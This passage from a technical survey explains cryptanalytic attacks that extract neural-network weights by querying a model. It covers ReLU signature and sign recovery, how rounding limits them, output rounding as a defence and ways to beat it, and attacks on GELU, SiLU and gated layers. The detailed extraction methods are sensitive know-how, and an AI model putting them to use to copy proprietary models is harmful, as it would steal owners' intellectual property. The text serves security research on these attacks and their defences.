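2h₁ + 4h₃ + 3h₁ = 5h₁ + 4h₃

The weight on b must therefore be 4, and the first point then gives 3 for c and 2 for a. In practice, each measurement also has its own unknown multiplier, which the attacker solves for at the same time. To avoid combining points from different neurons, the method accepts a match only if there are more equations than unknowns, because equations from different neurons would then almost certainly contradict each other. With this change, the attack could use at least 90% of the critical points on the target layer instead of 6%.

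The second mistake is assigning a critical point to the wrong layer. The 2020 method relies on deeper neurons' signatures not matching one another, but Liu and colleagues found that they often do. If the same neurons are on at two critical points of a deeper neuron, in every layer between that neuron and the target layer, those layers act as the same linear function at both points. The two signatures then match, and the deeper neuron looks like one in the target layer.

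One test for such false matches uses the shape of the critical surface. For a neuron in the target layer, this surface bends only where it meets neurons that the attacker has already recovered. The attacker predicts about 100 places where the surface should cross those neurons, then queries the network to check whether the surface is there. If it isn't, it has bent on an unknown neuron, which means the critical point comes from a deeper layer. Some false matches pass this test, and the attacker removes most of them by discarding groups of signatures that are unusually small, lack many weights, or also match points already identified as coming from deeper layers.

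### Eight hidden layers

Liu and colleagues also improved sign recovery by combining the wiggle with the linear equations. When a layer has too few independent equations to find all its signs, the attacker uses the wiggle's most confident results to eliminate some unknowns and then solves for the rest. On the CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million parameters, the wiggle alone gave 15 wrong signs when limited to a million critical points, while the combined method gave none. As in the earlier test, the researchers assumed that the attacker already had the signatures and all preceding layers.

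They first tested signature recovery one layer at a time, giving the attack the true weights of every earlier layer. On a 784-16×8-1 network, the shape on which Foerster and colleagues' attack had stalled at the fourth layer, the attack recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each deeper layer. A weight is effective if it can influence the output for some permitted input.

A real attacker has to build each layer on their own imperfect copies of the earlier ones. Under this condition, the attack reached the end of two networks with eight neurons per hidden layer. The MNIST network took less than two hours and about 300 million queries on a desktop processor, and the CIFAR-10 network took about 20 hours and 930 million queries. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 signatures, and those too imprecisely to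 continue.

The attack recovered 99.7% and 99.9% of the effective weights in the two completed networks. These figures are misleadingly high because nearly all the weights in such narrow networks are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract. In the MNIST network, 6,272 of the 6,728 weights connect the pixels to the first hidden layer. The attack recovered between 85% and 93% of the effective weights in that network's fifth to eighth layers.

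Liu and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of inputs for which no missing weight matters. Coverage was 75% for the MNIST network and 73% for the CIFAR-10 network. On roughly those shares of inputs, the copies' relative errors were at most 0.003% and 0.04%, respectively. The copies may be wrong on the remaining quarter, so they are good partial copies but not functionally equivalent to the original networks.

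More queries would find some of the missing weights but not all. The attacker can measure the weight between two neurons only at a critical point of the later neuron where the earlier one is on. If the earlier neuron is off along the later one's entire critical surface, the attacker can't measure the weight, even though both neurons may be on together elsewhere. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. One unreachable weight, in the seventh layer of the MNIST network, affected 11% of inputs. In the layer-by-layer tests, doubling the number of critical points raised the MNIST network's coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8%. In the 16-neuron network, which had no unreachable weights, doubling raised coverage from 71% to 80%.

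The attack could also set each input number anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, far outside the range of a normal pixel, which a real service might not allow. The researchers chose this range so that most neurons would switch somewhere within it. An attacker limited to valid images would probably face more neurons that never switch.

### Vector outputs and distillation

Two papers from 2026 add to the attacker's methods without reaching greater depth. The first makes better use of each answer. Most attacks measure the slope of a single output, but a classifier with ten classes returns ten numbers. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, use all of them. Suppose a neuron has the signature 1, −3, 2, and one unit of its activity changes three outputs by 2, −1 and 4. The output slopes then change across the critical surface as follows:

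| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | −6 | 4 |
| Output 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Output 3 | 4 | −12 | 8 |

Every row is a multiple of the signature. Rounding disturbs each row differently, so the attacker can improve the estimate by finding the single direction that best fits all the rows. This takes no extra queries, because the target returns the whole vector anyway. Abad and colleagues report more accurate signatures, especially in 32-bit arithmetic.

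The columns are also multiples of one another, in the ratio 2 : −1 : 4. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, this ratio gives its outgoing weights. The researchers say this information does not directly strengthen a complete attack, because the output layer is already easy to recover.

The second paper, *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), starts from an incomplete extraction. It keeps the recovered weight directions, estimates the biases, and trains the rest of the copy on the target's labels, a technique called distillation. On two CIFAR-10 targets, the copies chose the same class as the target for 56% and 58% of inputs, which was better than distillation alone but far from functional equivalence. On the two smallest artificial targets, agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9%.

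The intended attacker sees only labels, but the experiments also used the target's gradients, hidden activations and true weights. When Biswas and colleagues ran one step of sign recovery without the true weights, the signs became less accurate, yet the final copies still agreed with the targets on most inputs. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the right weights, because training can compensate for wrong ones.

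One of their comparisons does bear on depth. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, the method recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, because a Leaky ReLU never blocks a signal completely and so gives the attacker more independent measurements. But the advantage did not appear in every layer or architecture.

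### Convolutional, recurrent and unknown architectures

Image models often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that such a layer is a fully connected layer in which many weights are zero and the others repeat. Canales-Martínez and colleagues concluded that their attack applies to convolutional layers without modification. However, both teams ran their experiments on fully connected networks, and treating a convolutional layer as fully connected can make it very wide.

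A convolutional layer with 16 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, has only 448 parameters. Applied at every position of a CIFAR-10 picture and written as a fully connected layer, it has 16,384 neurons, over five times as many as there are inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had no trouble with layers twice as wide as the input, but they warn that the wiggle may fail on much wider ones. An attacker who knows that the layer is convolutional could do better, because each filter repeats across positions and one complete signature per filter would be enough.

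Repeated weights could also help an attacker extract a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and uses the same weights at each step. Over ten steps, it behaves like a network with ten identical layers. If the service accepts short sequences, the attacker could in principle find the weights from the first two steps, without attacking a deep layer.

When the architecture is unknown, the width-guessing method of Shen and colleagues works best in shallow layers. In a deep layer, signature recovery may fail even if the guessed width is correct, so a failure is weaker evidence that the guess was wrong.

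### The results compared

The table lists the main experiments in which the attacker saw raw outputs. "Full" means the attack recovered every layer to high accuracy from queries. Parameter counts for the 2020 networks exclude biases.

| Work | Shape | Parameters | Training data | What the attack recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | MNIST or random (accounts differ) | Full | 3 million | Under 1 hour |
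| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Random | Full | 370,000 | – |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Random | Full | 230,000 | – |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 100-200×3-10 | About 103,000 | None (random weights) | Partial: signs only | – | 16–19 seconds per neuron in layers 1 and 2 |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 3072-256×8-10 | 1,249,802 | CIFAR-10 | Partial: signs only | – | 32 minutes (projected, 256 cores) |
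| Foerster and colleagues | Two hidden layers | 16,721 | MNIST | Full | – | 98 minutes |
| Foerster and colleagues | 784-16×8-1 | 14,481 | MNIST | Partial: stuck at layer 4 | – | Over 36 hours on layer 4 |
| Liu and colleagues | 784-8×8-1 | About 6,800 | MNIST | Nearly full: 75% coverage | 300 million | Under 2 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | 3072-8×8-10 | About 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | Nearly full: 73% coverage | 930 million | 20 hours |
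| Liu and colleagues | 784-16×8-1 | 14,481 | MNIST | Partial: stopped at layer 7 | 590 million | 8 hours |

The experiment on the network with the most parameters recovered only signs. The largest full extraction is still the one from 2020, on a network with a single hidden layer.

### Separating depth from width

Comparing whole networks mixes the effects of depth and width, but some of the timings by Foerster and colleagues nearly separate them. For width, they recovered the second layer of networks with two hidden layers, trained on random data. As the width of both layers rose from 32 to 128, the second layer's parameter count rose about 16-fold. The number of queries rose 18- or 19-fold, depending on the training run, and the time to recover signatures rose between 34- and 46-fold. The attack kept working over this range, with queries and time growing steadily.

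The attack recovered the second layer, which has 272 parameters, in two MNIST networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer. This took 19 seconds in the network with two hidden layers and 470 seconds in the one with eight. Part of the reason is that a deeper network has more neurons outside the target layer, and their critical points interfere with the attack. But the target layer's share of all the neurons fell from a half to an eighth, which would account for only a fourfold slowdown. The comparison is rough, because differences in training alone changed some extraction times ninefold. Targeting a deeper layer had a much larger effect, since the attack failed to finish the fourth layer.

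Width can reduce one of the problems that depth creates. In a wide network, two critical points of a deeper neuron rarely have exactly the same neurons on and off in between, so false matches are uncommon. Liu and colleagues tested this on the fourth layer of a 784-256×16-1 network, using 100,000 critical points. They obtained 189 groups of more than two matching signatures. Only three came from the wrong layer, and these were small and easy to filter out.

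But 189 groups is also fewer than the layer's 256 neurons. Only about 12% of the critical points belonged to the fourth layer, and comparison time grows at least with the square of the number of points. The researchers found a quick way to discard many points from deeper layers, since the weights computed from them vary more than those computed from fourth-layer points. They estimated that this would make the comparisons at least five times faster, but they reached the limits of their hardware before collecting enough points to measure the gain.

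None of these experiments is a complete attack on a network that is both wide and deep. The eight-layer networks that Liu and colleagues extracted have 448 weights between their hidden layers. The CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million parameters also has eight hidden layers, but it has 458,752 weights between them, 1,024 times as many.

The immediate obstacle for narrow networks is that small errors accumulate. Given the true weights of the first six layers, the attack recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in the seventh layer of the 16-neuron network. Using its own estimates of those six layers, it recovered 76% and had to stop. Liu and colleagues identify floating-point imprecision as the main limit on their complete attack, even though the target computed its outputs in 64-bit precision.

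## How rounding limits what queries reveal

Most extraction attacks measure slopes by subtracting two nearly equal outputs. The digits on which the outputs agree cancel, so if the target computes in 16 bits, little remains except rounding error. This makes most of the attacks described so far unworkable at the precision of production models. But the problem comes largely from measuring slopes this way, and other methods lose much less precision.

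### The best step size

The simplest way to measure a slope is to query the target at x and at x + h, subtract the outputs and divide by h. For a smooth function this gives

(f(x + h) − f(x)) / h ≈ f′(x) + ½h·f″(x)

The last term is an error caused by the curve bending between the two points, and it shrinks as h gets smaller. The computer also rounds each output, changing it by at most a fraction u. If the outputs are around 1, their difference can be wrong by about 2u, and dividing by h turns this into 2u/h, which grows as h gets smaller. Leaving out the constants,

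error ≈ h + u/h

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal. That happens at h = √u, and the error is then also around √u.

For example, f(x) = x² has a true slope of 2 at x = 1. Suppose the target rounds its outputs to BF16, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart.

| Step h | Exact output at 1 + h | Rounded output | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
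| 0.06 | 1.1236 | 1.125 | 2.08 |
| 0.01 | 1.0201 | 1.0234 | 2.34 |
| 0.001 | 1.0020 | 1 | 0 |

The largest step introduces error because the curve bends, and the smallest doesn't change the output. The best of the four steps is 0.06, about √u for BF16.

An attacker can reduce the error by querying on both sides of x, because most of the error from bending then cancels. The error becomes h² + u/h, which is at best around u^(2/3). Second derivatives, which are useful against smooth activations, are harder to measure. The simplest formula divides by h², so its error is about h + u/h² and can't get much below u^(1/3).

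| Format | Rounding error u | Slope, one-sided | Slope, two-sided | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FP32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.004 |
| FP16 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| BF16 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

BF16 does worse than FP16, although both use 16 bits, because it uses more of them to cover a wide range of sizes and fewer for precision.

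These figures are somewhat optimistic because they count only the rounding of the final output, while a real target also rounds at many intermediate steps. Rounding error is also proportional to the whole output, including parts that don't interest the attacker. In FP16, an output near 1,000 can change only in steps of 0.5, so a large constant added to the output can hide a small change completely.

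### Larger steps on ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear within each piece, so the first error term disappears there and only u/h remains. The error is therefore smallest when the step is as large as the piece allows. If the piece is 0.01 wide, the error is about 0.000006 in FP32 and 0.05 in FP16. Adding neurons generally divides the input space into smaller pieces, which forces smaller steps and increases the error.

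The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues used much smaller steps, down to about a millionth. At that size, the error is around 10⁻¹⁰ in FP64 but 6% in FP32. In FP16, the two outputs will almost always round to the same number.

Abad and colleagues tried widening the interval as far as possible in each direction, which requires the attacker to know whether it contains a kink. One test compares the output at the midpoint with the average of the outputs at the two ends, which should be equal on a straight line. Rounding also makes any such test less reliable. Abad and colleagues found that wider intervals could improve the estimates when the test worked, but could make them worse at low precision, when the test accepted intervals that contained a kink.

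### Errors passed from layer to layer

Recovering a network layer by layer makes the problem worse, because the attacker uses each recovered layer to compute the inputs to the next. Suppose a second-layer neuron has weights 2 and 3 on the first-layer outputs h₁ and h₂. One input change raises both outputs by 1, so the neuron's sum rises by 5. Another raises h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 0.9, so the sum rises by 4.7. The attacker subtracts and finds that 0.1 times the second weight is 0.3, so the second weight is 3 and the first is 2.

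Now suppose a small error in the recovered first layer leads the attacker to compute the second change in h₂ as 0.91 instead of 0.9. The target's response is still 4.7, so the attacker concludes that 0.09 times the second weight is 0.3. This gives 3.33 for the second weight and 1.67 for the first. An error of about 1% in the first layer causes errors of 11% and 17% in the second layer's weights.

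The amplification is large because the two input changes had almost the same effect on the first layer. An attacker would prefer changes with very different effects, but in deeper layers the earlier ReLUs restrict the choice. According to Zheng and colleagues, a 2026 error analysis by Duo Xu, Liu Zhang and Zilong Wang documents how differentiation and the linear equations that follow it amplify rounding errors in extraction attacks.

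If every layer multiplied the error by ten, an attack that started with an error of √u would lose all accuracy after about eight layers in FP64, fewer than four in FP32, and fewer than two in either 16-bit format. The factor of ten is only an illustration, since the true factor depends on the network and the queries.

The published errors are consistent with some growth with depth. In the 2020 experiments, the largest weight error was about 1 × 10⁻¹² for the 80-40-20-1 network and 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the 40-20-10-10-1 network, which has one more hidden layer but far fewer weights. This compares only one network of each shape, so other differences between them could explain the larger error.

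Error can grow with a network's size even when its depth stays the same. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports attacks on networks that use PReLU, a Leaky ReLU with a learned multiplier for negative sums. In networks with a single hidden layer, the largest error rose between 5-fold and 14-fold, depending on the version of the attack, as the number of parameters grew from 561 to 8,385.

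Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected the required bits of precision to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. The illustration above is consistent with this, because a tenfold loss of precision per layer amounts to about 3.3 bits, and the total therefore grows in proportion to depth. However, the attacker can't choose how many bits the target uses. They can do their own calculations in as many digits as they like, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, this doesn't restore information that the target's rounding has removed.

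### Rounding outputs as a defence

A company could try to exploit this weakness by deliberately rounding its model's outputs. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja) tested this on small ReLU networks that computed in FP64 and rounded only the final output. With N-bit rounding, the possible outputs were 2^(1−N) apart.

The original 2020 program extracted eight of nine targets without meaningful rounding. With 32-bit rounding, which left possible output values 0.0000000005 apart, it extracted none. The defence changed the outputs by an average of about one part in ten billion, which few users would notice. Noman and colleagues describe this change as smaller than FP64's own rounding error, but it is roughly a million times larger.

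They then designed an attack for rounded outputs that uses larger steps. Suppose the outputs are rounded to multiples of 0.01 and the true slope is 0.5. A step of 0.001 changes the exact output by 0.0005, which usually leaves the rounded output unchanged. If the attacker instead compares the points 1 unit away in each direction, the exact outputs differ by 1, or 100 rounding levels. Rounding can change this difference by at most one level, so the estimated slope is accurate to within 1%.

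The attack widens the interval until the output has changed by about 64 levels, using the midpoint test to check for kinks. If the linear piece is too small for that, the attack accepts fewer levels, but it discards the point if there are fewer than four. It then gets the neurons' signatures from the differences between slopes in neighbouring pieces.

On networks with 10 and 20 hidden neurons, this attack succeeded in all six runs with 20-bit rounding, five of six with 18-bit and one of six with 16-bit. More queries didn't help below the threshold. On a network with 40 hidden neurons, the attack used 12 million queries at 18 bits and produced a copy with an average relative error of 35%. At 8 bits, it used 48 million queries and the error was 74%.

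The study counts any copy with an average error below 50% as a success, a far more lenient standard than in most extraction work. The best copies, made at 32 bits, had errors of around 0.01%.

For outputs near 1, FP32 is about as fine as 24-bit rounding on this scale, FP16 as 11-bit and BF16 as 8-bit. The attack therefore works on outputs at FP32 precision and mostly fails at 16-bit precision. The exception was a single run on a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, where the copy's error was about 12% at 16 bits and 11% at 8 bits. The researchers call this result preliminary, but it doesn't fit well with their conclusion that 8-bit rounding is safe.

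The threshold may also apply only to attacks that count levels, rather than to output rounding in general. If the target computes precisely and rounds only at the end, the rounded output jumps at exact input values. With a slope of 0.5 and levels 0.01 apart, the jumps are 0.02 apart. An attacker who can make very fine changes to the input could find two neighbouring jumps by binary search and calculate the slope from the distance between them. Each query halves the search interval, which gives one more bit of precision. Hard-label attacks use the same principle to locate the boundary between two classes. Binary search works less well if the target also rounds its intermediate results, because the jumps then shift irregularly.

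### Fitting many queries at once

Bending causes error because the attacker treats a curve as a straight line. An attacker who knows the curve's formula and lacks only its parameters can fit the formula directly, so the queries no longer need to be close together.

In the earlier example, suppose the attacker knows that the target computes a·x² but doesn't know a. They query it at 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and the BF16 outputs are 0.4902, 0.8086, 1.2109 and 1.6875. Two of these are slightly too high and two slightly too low. A least-squares fit gives a = 0.9992, so the estimated slope at x = 1 is 1.998. The error is about 50 times smaller than with the best step in the table.

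Rounding limits an attack less when the attacker never divides a rounding error by a small number and the rounding errors at different inputs partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so four times as many queries halve it. Repeating a query to a deterministic target wouldn't help, because the rounding error would be the same.

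A network has far more than one unknown, and a fit that starts from random weights can settle on the wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore first estimate each part of a transformer block separately, using averages and least-squares fits over many queries. They then adjust all the weights together to minimize

Σᵢ ‖copy(Xᵢ) − output for Xᵢ‖²

where the Xᵢ are the input sequences they have sent. (They add a small term that keeps the attention weights consistent with an earlier estimate.) This step reuses outputs that the attacker already has, and a separate set of outputs decides which version of the copy to keep. The copies' outputs were within 1% of the target's even in BF16.

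Joint fitting also reduces how much error carries over from one layer to the next, because the final adjustment can correct a mistake made in an earlier step. It still needs the right formula and a fairly close first estimate, and it won't average out a systematic error in the target's arithmetic.

### Quantized weights and outputs that vary

Companies often quantize a model before serving it, which means storing its weights in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4. This hinders extraction less than rounding the outputs does. In tests by Noman and colleagues, the original attack worked almost perfectly on networks with 16-bit weights and broke down at 8 bits, whereas rounding the outputs to 32 bits stopped it completely. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, but if that network still computes in FP64, the attacker can measure its slopes as precisely as before.

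Coarse weights might help an attacker. If a neuron's weights are small whole numbers times a common scale, a measured signature of 1 : −2.97 : 2.02 is probably 1 : −3 : 2. Correcting the signature would remove the error before it reached the next layer. But the attacker would need to know how the company had quantized the model, and many systems use a different scale for each group of weights. Production systems may also round the values that pass between layers, and that rounding does make the outputs less precise.

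The same query can also give different outputs at different times. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In BF16, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. A busy server processes requests from several customers in one batch, and both the size of the batch and the hardware can change the order of the additions.

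This looks like random noise to an attacker. Repeating each query 100 times and averaging the results reduces independent noise tenfold, but it would raise the largest 2020 extraction from 3 million queries to 300 million. The laboratory experiments used the researchers' own targets without other customers' traffic, so they don't show how many extra queries an attacker would need on a real service.

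Noise can also make it useful for an attacker to repeat a query. Suppose the exact output is 0.3 and the target returns whole numbers. Ordinary rounding always returns 0. Stochastic rounding returns 1 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average of 100 answers is typically within 0.05 of the exact value. Noman and colleagues conclude that random rounding or added noise with an average of zero would mainly raise the number of queries an attacker needs. Variation from batching may not average to zero, so the attacker might recover the target's typical output instead of the exact one.

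### Stored bits and the same behaviour

Rounding makes it very hard to recover the exact numbers a company has stored, even setting aside the multipliers and products that no query can separate. In FP16, the next number after 1 is about 1.001. Suppose a weight of 1 contributes 0.1 to an output of about 100, where neighbouring FP16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Replacing the weight with 1.001 changes the output by 0.0001 before rounding. This would change the rounded output for only about one input in 600, and rounding inside the network could hide the change even for those inputs.

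For the same reason, the lost bits have little effect on the outputs. Zheng and colleagues note that the number formats in their results describe the test conditions and don't imply exact recovery of the stored weights. They ran their copies in FP64 even when the target used BF16. For someone who wants a working model, a reasonable standard is that the copy's outputs differ from the target's by no more than the target's own outputs vary between batches.

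Small errors in a finished copy also don't always grow the way they do during an attack. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studied this in approximate copies made by measuring a device's power use. A ReLU can remove an error because it turns the correct and erroneous sums into zero if both are negative. Rounding can also remove an error in a sum's last digits. Convolutional layers made errors more likely, while ReLUs made them less likely. The approximate copies were still accurate enough to help an attacker design adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the original model misclassifies them.

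## Experiments on smooth activations: GELU, SiLU and gated feed-forward layers

Canales-Martínez and colleagues excluded smooth activations from their attack because these functions have no kinks. Their paper cites Fefferman, who proved a theorem in 1994 about networks that use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1. He showed that the complete output of such a network determines its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the neurons. The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the output, so it isn't a practical attack. In 2026, researchers published attacks on plain networks with smooth activations, and then on the gated layers that many language models use.

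### Straight stretches on either side of a bend

GELU and SiLU curve noticeably only near s = 0. At s = 5, where ReLU outputs 5, SiLU outputs 4.967 and GELU 4.999999. At s = −5, where ReLU outputs 0, they output −0.033 and −0.000001. The attack by Asselineau and colleagues works on activations that approach a straight line outside a narrow zone, including the sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends.

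If the earlier neuron, with weights 2, −6 and 4 and an outgoing weight of 3, uses SiLU, the output's slopes along the three inputs still change by almost exactly 6, −18 and 12 between a point well before the bend and a point well after it. However, the attacker has to measure the slopes at points further apart than for a ReLU, and if another neuron bends between them, its weights also affect the differences. Higher derivatives help the attacker avoid this. The second derivative is close to zero on a straight stretch and usually clearly different from zero in a bend, so it shows where each stretch ends.

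The attacker can also use the bend itself. If this neuron is in its bend and all the others are on straight stretches, the output's second derivative with respect to inputs i and j is

3·φ″(s)·wᵢ·wⱼ

where φ″ is the second derivative of the activation. Pairing input 1 with each of the three inputs gives 4, −12 and 8, all multiplied by the same factor 3φ″(s). The ratios are again 1 : −3 : 2, which is the neuron's signature.

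Asselineau and colleagues report that signatures are easier to recover for several activations than for ReLU. One likely reason is that the attacker can use almost any point in a smooth activation's bend but must find a ReLU's kink by binary search. Another is that smooth neurons, like Leaky ReLU neurons, rarely block a signal completely, which should help the attacker in deeper layers.

Smoothness also removes an ambiguity about the size of a neuron's weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the network's output. The same change to a SiLU neuron makes its bend half as wide, which does alter the output, so queries can reveal the true size of the incoming weights.

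The sign problem remains for SiLU and GELU. A wrong sign changes the function by a linear term, because SiLU(s) − SiLU(−s) = s, and the same identity holds for GELU and for ReLU, where max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s. Either sign works for a sigmoid σ, because σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s). The attacker can compensate for a wrong sign by negating the neuron's outgoing weights and adjusting the next layer's biases.

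Keeping the activation function secret doesn't stop the attack either, since Asselineau and colleagues found that an attacker can identify it from queries. SiLU and GELU, for example, can be distinguished by their second derivatives, which both have a peak at s = 0 and a shallow negative dip on either side. The dips are about 7% as deep as the peak is high for SiLU and about 14% for GELU, whatever the neuron's weights are.

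In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) extend extraction to other activations, including several with corners or jumps. One of these, HardTanh, leaves sums between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets values outside that range to the nearer limit. They demonstrate attacks with both raw outputs and hard labels, and discuss whether mixing several activations in one network would make it more secure.

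### Separating neurons by their curvature

In a wide layer, many neurons are in their bends at once, and their second derivatives add up. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, separate them by comparing several outputs. They use the Hessian, the table of an output's second derivatives for every pair of inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, the Hessian of one output is

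H = Σⱼ vⱼ·φ″(sⱼ)·wⱼwⱼᵀ

Here wⱼ is the vector of neuron j's incoming weights, vⱼ is its outgoing weight to that output, and wⱼwⱼᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of its incoming weights. Another output has different outgoing weights, so its Hessian combines the same matrices with different coefficients.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, with weights (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker measures the Hessians of outputs A and B at the same point.

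| | Input 1 with itself | Input 1 with input 2 | Input 2 with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for neuron 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Products for neuron 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Output A (neuron 1 + neuron 2) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Output B (2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2) | −7 | 1 | 7 |

The attacker sees only the last two rows. They know that for a single neuron, the first number times the third equals the square of the second, as in 1 × 4 = 2². They therefore look for a combination A + t·B with this property:

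(10 − 7t)(5 + 7t) = (5 + t)²

The solutions are t = 1 and t = −½. The first gives 3, 6 and 12, which is three times the row for neuron 1. The second gives 13.5, 4.5 and 1.5, which is 1.5 times the row for neuron 2. The attacker now knows the neurons' weights point along (1, 2) and (3, 1), but not their signs, because (−1, −2) has the same products as (1, 2).

Larger layers need a numerical search. Hasan and Vassilev form 16 random mixtures of the outputs and use an optimizer to adjust a set of candidate directions until they reproduce the Hessians of all 16. Mathematical work by Fornasier and others had already linked derivatives to weights, and Hasan and Vassilev turned that link into an attack on the feed-forward networks of trained transformers.

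Estimating all the second derivatives at a point takes one query at the point itself, two for each input and four for each pair of inputs. With d inputs, the total is 2d² + 1 queries, or 8,193 for 64 inputs. This total doesn't depend on the number of outputs, because each query returns the whole output vector. If the attacker had to measure the 16 mixtures separately, they would need 131,088 queries.

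The targets were small image classifiers with four transformer blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. Each block's feed-forward network had 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. The table shows the share of neurons whose recovered direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the true one, for one target of each type. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The measure ignores signs.)

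| Hessians used | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 66% | 36% |
| 16 | 87% | 92% |
| 32 | 88% | 95% |

Four Hessians can't be enough, because they contain 8,320 independent numbers and the search has 8,576 unknowns. The optimizer could still find wrong directions that closely reproduced the four Hessians. Eight Hessians contain enough numbers in principle, but small errors in them greatly change the answer.

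With 16 Hessians, the average cosine across three targets of each type was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. This is far better than chance, since two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. But a cosine of 0.90 means an angle of 26 degrees, so the recovery is rough compared with the ReLU attacks. Better measurements would not have helped much, since the share of neurons with a cosine above 0.90 was the same when Hasan and Vassilev gave the search exact Hessians computed from a GELU target's own weights.

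To build a working copy, they kept the recovered directions and fitted the remaining parameters to 12,000 more queries. They then replaced the original classifier's feed-forward network with the copy. The modified classifier chose the same class as the original for 93% of test images with GELU and 95% with SiLU. High agreement was easier to achieve because the rest of the classifier was unchanged.

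This attack contradicts the older belief about smooth activations. A ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the method reveals nothing about a ReLU layer. Even with smooth activations, the method can barely detect a neuron at a point far from its bend, where it has almost no curvature. The attacker then has to repeat the measurements elsewhere, using another 8,193 queries per point. Rounding the outputs to four decimal places stopped the attack at its usual step size of 0.01 but not at 0.3.

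### Splitting a gated unit with x and −x

Hasan and Vassilev left gated layers to future work. A SwiGLU unit has two sets of incoming weights, so the formula above doesn't apply to it. Asselineau and colleagues don't cover gated layers either, because they analyze activations that act on one weighted sum at a time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovers gated layers by querying inputs in opposite pairs, x and −x.

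Write g for the sum that goes through SiLU (the gate), u for the sum that multiplies the result (the value), and v for the outgoing weight. The unit contributes v·u·SiLU(g) to the output. SiLU has two parts:

SiLU(g) = g/2 + (g/2)·tanh(g/2)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, with tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Reversing g therefore reverses the first part and leaves the second unchanged. If the layer has no biases, replacing x with −x reverses both g and u. The average of the two answers, E, and half their difference, O, are then

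E = ½(f(x) + f(−x)) = v·u·g/2

O = ½(f(x) − f(−x)) = v·u·(g/2)·tanh(g/2)

A unit with a single input, a gate weight of 2, a value weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1 computes f(x) = 3x·SiLU(2x).

| x | f(x) | f(−x) | E | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03299 | 0.02701 | 0.03 | 0.00299 |
| 1 | 5.285 | 0.715 | 3 | 2.285 |
| 10 | 600 | 0.000001 | 300 | 300 |

The attacker doesn't know the gate weight a, or the product c of the value weight and the outgoing weight. When x is small, tanh(ax/2) is close to ax/2, so O is about a²c·x³/4. The measurement at x = 0.1 gives a²c ≈ 12. When x is large and positive, tanh(ax/2) is close to 1 or −1, so O is about |a|c·x²/2, and the measurement at x = 10 gives |a|c = 6. Dividing 12 by 6 gives |a| = 2, so c = 3.

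The sign of a has to come from E, because O would be the same with a gate weight of −2. E equals a·c·x²/2, which is 3 at x = 1, so a·c = 6 and a is positive. With a gate weight of −2, E would have been −3 at x = 1.

As with other products of weights, no query can split c into its two factors.

A real layer has thousands of units, and the attacker observes only the sum of their outputs. Shi and Fu first use Hessians to find the direction of each unit's gate weights. In the Hessian of a gated unit, the gate weights appear multiplied by themselves, as in wwᵀ, while the value weights appear only in products with the gate weights. The attacker can therefore search the measured Hessians for matrices of the form wwᵀ.

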